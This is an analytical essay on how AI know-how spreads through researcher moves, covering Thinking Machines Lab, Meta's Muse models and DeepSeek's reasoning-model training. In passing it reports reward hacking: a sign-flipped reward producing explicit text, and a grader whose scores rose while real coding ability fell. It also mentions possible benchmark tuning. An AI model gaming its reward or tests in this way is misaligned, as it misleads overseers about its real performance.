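People who leave together can, for example, remember more of a company's failures than one person could, and they can correct each other's versions. In the 2019 paper on human feedback, OpenAI's researchers describe how a change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. They had told human raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write such text fluently. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

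Finance has better statistical evidence on this. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed star analysts at investment banks who changed employer. The analysts' performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The fall was largest for those who moved without colleagues or went to a less capable firm. An analyst's job is very different from training a model, and analysts who could bring a team may have been better placed to begin with. Still, the study suggests that some of what looks like individual skill depends on colleagues.

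Groups also bring shared mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, but DeepMind overturned that advice in 2022. When everyone at a new company has learned the same rule, they may not think to question it.

### Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 to 2026

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left the company in September 2024. Nolan reports that Thinking Machines Lab had a team of about 60, including 20 from OpenAI, when Murati announced it the following February. Murati's co-founders were Barret Zoph, who had managed OpenAI's post-training team; John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI; Lilian Weng, who had led safety work there; Luke Metz; and Andrew Tulloch. Schulman had also spent about six months at Anthropic, so the new company could draw on experience from two frontier developers.

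Thinking Machines Lab had far more money than Anthropic had at the same stage. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. According to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), this was the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. In March 2026 the company agreed to a deal with Nvidia for a gigawatt of computing capacity.

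Thinking Machines Lab's first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. Customers use it to adapt open models made by other developers, so it is evidence of the company's skill in post-training but not in pretraining. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), in May 2026 the company previewed what it calls interaction models, which are built for live conversation and have an internal sense of time, but only selected partners could use them.

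Thinking Machines Lab released the first large model of its own on 15 July 2026. *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion for each token, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the same arithmetic as before, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 90 times as much as for Anthropic's model of 2021. The company said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and presented it as a good base for customers to adapt.

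Meanwhile, most of the founders had left.

| Co-founder | Left | Went to | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Left in June 2026, joined Google in August |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |

Tulloch left for Meta first, after Thinking Machines had turned down Meta's reported offer of about $1 billion for the whole company. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts Tulloch's package at a reported $1.5 billion over six years, three-quarters of the total Thinking Machines had raised. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reports that Tulloch stayed until Meta had launched its Muse family of open models, and that the reason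 for leaving is unclear.

The researchers who left in January moved as a group. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, reports that Zoph, Metz and a senior researcher, Sam Schoenholz, were unhappy with the company's direction and asked Murati to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. The three had already discussed joining either OpenAI or Meta together. At OpenAI, Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph.

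OpenAI put Zoph in charge of selling AI to businesses, but he left after five months, according to *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026), on the Spanish site TIC's en la Web. By late August, Metz was moving to Meta, as Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, and Zoph was moving to Google. In a statement carried by the Chinese site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), Google's spokesperson said the company looked forward to Zoph bringing expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to its Gemini team. Recruiters evidently value these researchers' knowledge, but a press statement is not evidence that Google learned anything.

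Weng left in July, citing illness and stress, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that Weng was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to build better AI (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). By April 2026, The Next Web had counted nine people who had left the founding team, five for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for xAI. It called them a majority of the team the company was built around. That may be true of a small inner circle, but nine is only 15% of the 60 people Nolan describes.

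The company continued to operate. Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used programming library PyTorch, became chief technology officer, and staff numbers were back to around 200 by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Two weeks after releasing Inkling, the company released a version with about a quarter as many weights and comparable performance. A second generation followed in November, including a small open model described in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026). Perhaps the know-how had spread to colleagues before the founders left, or new recruits had brought enough of their own.

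### Whether know-how was enough

Both teams could build large models, but they drew on more than know-how from OpenAI. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but also used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which is a form of distillation. The founders included people who had run post-training at OpenAI, so they presumably could have managed without this data, but using a rival's public model was probably quicker than recreating everything they remembered. The company says its next model will not use such data.

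The AI educator Sebastian Raschka points to several less common features in Inkling, so it is not simply a copy of an existing design. For example, every layer includes short convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring tokens.

The time each company took to build its own first large model is a fairer comparison of know-how than the time it took to ship a product and earn money. The Next Web reports that shipping a product and earning money took OpenAI about five years, Anthropic three and Thinking Machines nine months. But Anthropic had a working Claude long before it chose to release one, and the nine months seem to refer to Tinker, which relied on other companies' models.

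| | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Early 2021 | February 2025 (announcement) |
| First large funding round | $124 million | About $2 billion |
| First large model of its own | December 2021, about 11 months | July 2026, about 17 months |
| Compute for pretraining | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Co-founders who left in the first 18 months | 0 of 7 | 4 of 6 |

These dates favour Anthropic, but its task was smaller. In 2021 a model with less than half of GPT-3's training compute was close to the best in the world, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. By 2025 a newcomer had to compete with companies that had spent years and billions of dollars on data centres, products and research. Knowledge of how OpenAI trained its models in 2024 was also becoming less useful while Thinking Machines raised money and hired staff.

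Thinking Machines Lab's later results suggest that it has narrowed the gap in some areas. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks in a test of speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCode, a programming test, it scored 25.4%, behind a DeepSeek model at 28.5% but well ahead of the 7.6% scored by Muse Spark Open, an open model from Meta, which had hired researchers from the lab. Thinking Machines Lab chose which tests to report.

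Capital may have mattered more for keeping staff than for training Inkling. Even at today's chip prices, Inkling's pretraining probably cost tens of millions of dollars, a small part of the $2 billion. But established developers could offer cash, shares that staff could soon sell, and more chips. Kahn and Goldman quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the January departures were mostly about money but also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans. In 2021, nobody was offering Anthropic's founders hundreds of millions of dollars to leave.

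Anthropic has since been good at keeping its other staff too. Nolan cites an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fast growth makes Anthropic's retention look better than it is, as it does with its ratio of hires to departures. Its founders had also left OpenAI over a shared disagreement, which may have made them harder to recruit. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of that shared purpose from the effect of starting before the bidding began.

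The choice of cases is also a problem, because Anthropic and Thinking Machines are famous partly for raising money and releasing models, while a group that left a frontier developer and failed quietly would attract little attention. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024, but it lost a co-founder to Meta and had not released a model by January 2026. Conversely, Kahn and Goldman note that DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models while recruiting from a different pool of talent.

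Thinking Machines may still succeed on a larger scale. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Whatever happens to the company, its founding team has already taken its experience to OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google. Anthropic's founders stayed together, so what they learned after 2021 has had fewer chances to reach rivals this way.

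## Meta's 2025 hiring of rivals' researchers and the models that followed

The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab had know-how but needed money and chips, which Meta had plenty of. In 2025, after a disappointing model, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, put them in a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and rebuilt its methods from scratch. The models that followed were much better. This case comes closer than any other to testing whether a company can buy knowledge by hiring, but Meta changed its leadership, data and spending at the same time, so the effect of the hiring is hard to separate out.

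### Llama 4 and the Scale AI deal

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two main versions, Maverick and Scout. The previous generation, Llama 3, had included some of the best models that anyone could download. But critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta later admitted that some of its published test results came from specialised versions it had not released. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the affair had made Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lose confidence in everyone involved.

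In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of the new unit. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the investment as a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. It also says Meta spent more than $1 billion buying out the venture fund of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

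### The recruits and their pay

By the end of June Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. Fortune named four who signed on one Friday: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced the unit in a memo to staff, which CNBC published, and described what eleven of the recruits had worked on. They included these eight:

| Recruit | Came from | Earlier work, according to the memo |
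|---|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; the "o" series of reasoning models |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o3 and several smaller reasoning models; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3 and GPT-4o; led the Perception team |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; led post-training for sound and images |
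| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining for Gemini; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Running models efficiently for customers |

Rae had also helped lead the DeepMind project that produced the 2022 finding on model size and training text. Between them, the eight had worked on pretraining, post-training and deployment. Several had been colleagues at OpenAI, so Meta was hiring part of a working team as well as individuals. The memo probably overstates their roles, since large groups built all of these models and Zuckerberg wanted to impress staff.

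Meta kept hiring after the summer. Kan and colleagues list Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI, as well as the recruits from Thinking Machines Lab. In April 2026 Meta hired three people who had worked on OpenAI's computing infrastructure. One of them had left by July, unhappy with the culture of Meta's infrastructure group.

Most of the contracts are not public. Kahn reports packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares, and Kan and colleagues say that some exceeded $1 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, but Lucas Beyer, whom Meta recruited from OpenAI's Zurich office, then publicly denied receiving one.

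Even the large pay packages are small next to Meta's spending on computers. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Already Bleeding AI Talent Two Months Into Hiring Spree* reports that the company expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025. A $200 million package spread over four years costs $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of that. A researcher who made Meta's training runs slightly more efficient could be worth the money without knowing any decisive secret.

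### Early departures

At least three researchers had resigned from the unit by late August 2025, and two of them had returned to OpenAI after less than a month, according to Gizmodo, which drew on reporting by WIRED and Business Insider. Business Insider counted at least eight departures, but these included engineers and a product leader, and some had been at Meta for years. WIRED reported that Zhao had also tried to return to OpenAI, and had signed employment papers, before Meta announced Zhao's appointment as the unit's chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson said it was normal for some people to stay in their current job after an intense recruiting process. Meta also split the unit into four groups in August.

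The two researchers who returned to OpenAI had time to share little more than simple ideas with Meta, and they may have learned whom Meta had hired and what it planned to build.

### How Artificial Analysis scores models

Because Meta had published misleading results for Llama 4, outside tests are a better guide to what came next. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0.1, which it used in late 2026, the index is an average of four categories:

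Index = 0.25 × knowledge work + 0.25 × coding + 0.25 × science + 0.25 × general

Nine tests make up the four categories. Of the 25 points for coding, up to 15 come from a test in which models change real open-source programs, and up to 10 from tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The general category includes 3,000 factual questions, with up to 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

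A model can therefore improve its score by declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 73% for Meta's first Muse model to 38% for its successor, while accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. At the current weights, the lower hallucination rate would add 1.75 points to the score and the lower accuracy would subtract 0.4.

The index is independent in that Artificial Analysis does the testing. Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access to some Muse models, as other developers do with theirs. In one of the largest tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade the answers. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce any bias a judge has towards models from its own developer.

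The larger problem is that the index keeps changing. Version 4.0, in use when the first Muse model came out, averaged ten tests, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis revised the index in June, August and September 2026, and Raschka dates the first version 5.0 scores in his model gallery to 1 November. Scores from different versions can't be compared directly, so Meta's progress has to be measured by the gap between its scores and its rivals' on the same version.

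### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

| Month (2026) | Version | Meta's model | Score | Rivals on the same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.0 | Muse Spark | 52 | Behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| Early September | 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66; Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| September | 4.3 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
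| October | 4.3 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| November | 5.0 | Muse Wonder | 44 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 |

Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It was Meta's first reasoning model and, unlike the Llama models, was not available to download. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points and fourth place, compared with 18 points for Llama 4 Maverick, and concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in a single release. Part of the jump came from adding reasoning. Muse Spark came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro in an image-understanding test but was weaker on long practical tasks and coding.

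Kan and colleagues were less impressed, arguing that Muse Spark could count as a "relative regression" because Llama 3 had been the best open model of its day, whereas Muse Spark did worse on most tests than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open Chinese models from around the same time. On the June version of the index, Meta had caught up with these two developers, which had far less compute, but had not passed them. Muse Spark scored 43 after rescoring, while Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 and Kimi K2.6 43.

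By July, Meta had gained eight points on the same version of the index. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, still nine points behind the leader. Zuckerberg said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Meta was also aiming for low prices. Artificial Analysis estimated that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task, compared with $0.89 for GPT-5.4, which had the same score.

Meta's models improved faster over the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the best version of that model a score of 62, nine points above Muse Spark 1.1 on the same scale and four behind the leader. Most of the gains over the previous version came from practical, multi-step tasks. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers and Google seventh. Meta had overtaken Google on this index two months after Kan and colleagues predicted in July that it could do so within six.

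Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports that the Full version scored 56, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. However, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 57. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave the ordinary Muse Wonder a score of 44.

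These are different versions of Muse Wonder, which explains some of the reversal. The new tests probably explain more, because an older Meta model also scored lower on them. Muse Spark 1.3 had 48 points on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' tests and has 37 on its current model page, while GPT-6 Astra went from 53 to 57. The gap between the two models grew from 5 points to 20 without either developer having to change anything. Meta may have tuned its models to the kinds of task in the older tests, or the new tests may happen to include more of what its models do badly. Either way, its October result overstated how close it was to the leaders across a broader range of work. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

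### The claim of a tenfold saving in compute

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says it rebuilt its pretraining over nine months, changing the network design, optimisation procedure and data selection. It says the new recipe can match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. This is a more direct claim about methods than benchmark scores provide, since scores don't show whether Meta improved its methods or just used more compute.

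Meta arrived at this figure by training a series of small models and fitting a scaling law. It hasn't published the measurements, but the method works roughly as follows. Engineers train several small models with each recipe, using different amounts of compute C, and measure the prediction error L of each one. They then fit a curve to each set of results:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here a sets the height of the curve and b how quickly the error falls as compute grows. The engineers choose a target error and work out how much compute each recipe needs to reach it. The ratio between the two is the compute factor. If both curves have the same b, it is

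C(old) / C(new) = (a(old) / a(new))^(1/b)

If b is 0.05 and, with the same compute, the old recipe gives an error of 2.50 and the new one 2.23, then the compute factor is (2.50/2.23)^20, or about 10. The curves are so flat that the old recipe would need about ten times the compute to lower its error by 11%.

This also makes the result sensitive to small errors in the fit. If b is 0.055 for the new recipe and 0.050 for the old one, the compute factor doubles when the new recipe's compute grows a thousandfold, so a fivefold saving in small experiments would become tenfold at full scale. If the true slopes are equal, the saving would stay fivefold. Some improvements also shrink or disappear in larger models.

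Meta's published figures for Maverick, 17 billion active weights and about 22 trillion tokens, imply around 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute. If the claim holds at that scale, the new recipe would need less than 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just under twice what Anthropic used for its first large model in 2021. Maverick learned from a larger Meta model, Behemoth, during training, and Meta doesn't explain whether the comparison counts the compute used to train Behemoth.

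The size of a tenfold improvement also depends on the starting point. At the rate of algorithmic progress that RAND uses, a developer that kept pace would have gained a factor of about 2.8 between April 2025 and April 2026. The remaining factor of 3.6 equals about 15 months of average progress. So a company that had fallen 15 months behind and then caught up could truthfully report a tenfold improvement without discovering anything new. Meta also says that Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, which would suggest that it did more than catch up. But rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models, so the comparison probably leaves them out.

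The figure covers only pretraining, not the compute for reinforcement learning, the failed experiments, or the cost of better data. Meta also doesn't define the "specific level of performance" at which it compared the recipes. If it used test scores, choosing training data that resembled the tests would look like greater efficiency. Above all, the figure doesn't show where the improvements came from. It would be the same whether Rae had remembered them from DeepMind, a long-serving Meta engineer had thought of them, or the team had found them in a published paper.

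### Other explanations for the recovery

Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it trained Llama 4, so a lack of compute can't have been the main problem. More compute probably did help with Muse Wonder, which Meta trained at Prometheus, a new group of data centres in Ohio with about a gigawatt of power. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, and attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. Kan and colleagues expected Meta to have more AI compute than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though it needs much of that for advertising and recommendations. Meta has not disclosed the size or training data of its models, as *Life After Llama* notes for Muse Spark, so outsiders can't separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

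The Scale AI deal brought Meta expertise in data as well as a new leader. More than 1,000 physicians helped Meta prepare health data for Muse Spark, which then beat GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a difficult health test. This work required money and organisation, but not rivals' secrets. Meta went much further in 2026. Kan and colleagues report that in late May it assigned about 3,000 engineers to build tasks for reinforcement learning, and that it had begun recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to make the tasks realistic. These projects came too late for Muse Spark in April, but could have contributed to the gains in practical tasks over the summer. On a test of banking work, for example, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 35% in August and the best version of 1.3 scored 52% in September.

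Data and hiring overlap, however. A good task is hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that the model never succeeds, and its grader is hard to trick. Anthropic's engineers had been writing coding tasks for more than a year, according to Kan and colleagues. Recruits who had done similar work elsewhere would have known which kinds of task were worth writing.

Published methods could also have helped. DeepSeek described efficient ways to pretrain and run a large model in December 2024, and a way to train a reasoning model the following month. These reports came too late to affect most of Llama 4's pretraining, but a team starting again in summer 2025 could use them freely. Other developers were also improving quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of developers with a model above 50 points rose from two in early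 June to six in mid-July. One was Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 scored 57, six points more than Muse Spark 1.1. Moonshot had recruited from a different talent pool, so hiring OpenAI's researchers was not the only way to reach Meta's level.

The effect of the new management is harder to assess. Zuckerberg gave Wang's unit money, attention and permission to replace the old software. Meta's existing researchers might also have done well with nine months and the same freedom. Llama 4 was unusually weak for a company that had made Llama 3, so Meta's next model would probably have been better even with the old team.

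### How much credit the recruits deserve

Kan and colleagues are among those who think the hiring helped. They say a frontier model requires data, talent and compute, and argue that Meta is the only large technology company on course to be world-class in all three. But they call data the most underappreciated of the three, and warn that Meta could still fail, especially if it lets its top researchers leave. Meta credits a "ground-up overhaul" and the work of teams across the company, without singling out the recruits.

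Altman and LeCun doubted the plan from the start. Altman, who was competing for the same staff and had lost more researchers to Meta than anyone, called its approach mercenary and said the company lacked culture. LeCun, who had left Meta to start a company with a different approach, told the Financial Times that Wang had little research experience, and thought the newcomers were too committed to language models. Both spoke before Muse Spark came out, so they were predicting what the hires would achieve.

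Muse Spark's strengths fit the recruits' backgrounds fairly well. The recruits included people who had built OpenAI's reasoning models, and Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model. Yu and Bi had specialised in images and sound, and the model did especially well with images. Ren and Zhao had worked on OpenAI's smaller, cheaper models, and Muse Spark used far less text than most rivals to reach its answers, completing the index with 58 million tokens compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4. But Meta had good reasons to want these strengths anyway, because it sells camera glasses, runs Instagram and has to serve billions of people cheaply. Its own researchers were also experts in computer vision long before 2025.

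Microsoft is a rough comparison. It had contractual access to OpenAI's intellectual property for years, but Kan and colleagues think it failed to use it effectively. If they are right, this suggests that documents and code are less useful without the people who produced them, as Collins found with the TEA laser. However, until late 2025 Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted the models it could build on its own, so it had less opportunity to use that intellectual property.

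The recruits probably helped most with Muse Spark, because Meta had no reasoning model of its own at the time and several of them had built one elsewhere. They may have saved Meta months of trial and error. There is less reason to credit them for the later models, because new data projects and larger training runs had begun to contribute by then.

Meta could find out more by training small models with the old recipe, adding one change at a time, and measuring how much each contributed to the tenfold saving. Some changes only work in combination, so it would have to test those together. It could then check its code history to see who introduced each change and when, and search published papers to see whether the idea was already public. If most of the saving came from unpublished methods that recruits introduced in their first few months, hiring would be the best explanation. If it came mainly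 from published ideas or from engineers who had worked on Llama 4, the new management and the decision to start again would explain more of it.

Departures such as Andrew Tulloch's, reported in September 2026, could help outsiders judge whether recruits passed on their knowledge. If Meta continues to improve in the areas where its former recruits worked, their colleagues have probably absorbed what they knew. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because a researcher may leave when a project is already in trouble.

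## How reasoning models spread after OpenAI's o1

Meta recruited people who had built OpenAI's reasoning models, yet it was one of the last large developers to release a reasoning model. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all released one within six months of OpenAI. DeepSeek is the most useful to study, because it published its method and outsiders have traced its researchers' careers. Nobody has reported that any of its researchers came from OpenAI, so the case gives some idea of how far a method can spread without researchers moving between developers.

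### From Q* to R1

The first public hint came in November 2023, when Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery (RNZ, *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard*, 2023). A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter (The Decoder, *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*). The project was called Q* (Hetzner, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, 2023) and could reportedly solve simple maths problems (The Decoder), but rivals could not learn from these reports how it worked.

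OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, ten months later. Others soon followed.

| Date | Developer and model | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 weeks |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 14 weeks |
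| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1; Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | 19 weeks |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | 23 weeks |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 weeks |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | 19 months |

R1's performance was close to that of the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were new, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. o1 also did better on graduate-level science questions. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's model, reports that the model scored 77.5% on AIME.

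Release dates are only a rough guide to when each developer learned the method. OpenAI must have had a working model for some time before it announced o1. If Q* was an early form of the same work, as later press reports suggested, R1 came 14 months after the first leak. But a rival could also have learned the method long before releasing a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though Anthropic's reasoning model came out five months later.

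### How a reasoning model learns

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had been through pretraining only. Its engineers turned this into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by repeating a short loop:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer and have it write several solutions, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer. DeepSeek used 16 per problem.
2. Check each final answer with software. In mathematics, a program compares it with the correct answer. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
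3. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the solutions that did better than the group's average, and less likely to write the others.
4. Repeat with new problems.

The software also rewards the model for putting its answer in the required format, but it doesn't score the reasoning. Nobody shows the model how to check its work. Chains of reasoning that include checking presumably end in a right answer more often, so training makes them more common. Over 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

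In step 3, DeepSeek uses a formula that its researchers call group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If answer i earns reward r(i), its score is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the two right answers a lot and lowers the probability of the six wrong ones a little.

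More generally, if a share p of the answers is right, each right answer scores √((1 − p)/p). A single success in 16 attempts scores +3.87, while each of 15 successes in 16 scores +0.26, so the model learns most from rare successes. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

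To turn the scores into changes in the weights, the training software calculates ρ, the probability of an answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Leaving aside a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from an earlier version, it then tries to increase the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, a right answer stops contributing once it is 20% more likely than before. This keeps one lucky answer from changing the model too much.

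An older formula, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network to predict how well each answer will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO compares the answers with each other instead, which saves memory and computation.

### What the short version leaves out

A researcher could explain this loop in a five-minute phone call, but building a good reasoning model from it takes much more, and DeepSeek did not publish all of that at first. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, noted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that the January 2025 report omitted the training data, which he considered crucial, and the reinforcement learning infrastructure. A longer version, published in *Nature* that September, outlines both.

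Training a reasoning model first requires problems for it to solve. Guo and colleagues assembled 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 8,000 software bugs to fix. They excluded mathematical proofs because software couldn't easily check them. Contest websites don't publish all their tests, so for thousands of other programming problems the team had an older DeepSeek model write programs that generate tests. The team discarded tests that correct solutions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that incorrect solutions failed.

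The size of the starting model also matters. In early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, training brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked well only with models of 32 billion weights or more. A developer that tried it on a small model first, as most would to save money, could have concluded that it didn't work.

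Settings can be just as misleading. PPO's λ controls how much training relies on an answer's final result rather than on the second network's predictions along the way. Most open software sets λ to 0.95. On a mathematics test, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at that setting but nearly as well with λ at 1.0. They also had to choose ε carefully, because a low value discarded much of what the model could learn and a high one could make training unstable. They set ε to 10, fifty times the common value, in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1. A recruit could tell a new employer either number in a sentence, which could save weeks of confusion.

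The infrastructure is harder to pass on. Each round of training requires generating hundreds of long answers, checking them and updating a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek's software moves models out of the chips' memory when they aren't in use and runs the slow programs that check answers while other work continues.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use, because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, trained on about 800,000 selected answers, and ran reinforcement learning again with more varied tasks. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek needed a second model to grade replies. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that when training with this grader went on too long, the grader's scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The team therefore used the grader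 only in the last 400 of 1,700 rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, suggests that such grading became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

All this training took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $294,000. The figure excludes the base model, failed experiments and salaries.

### What OpenAI disclosed

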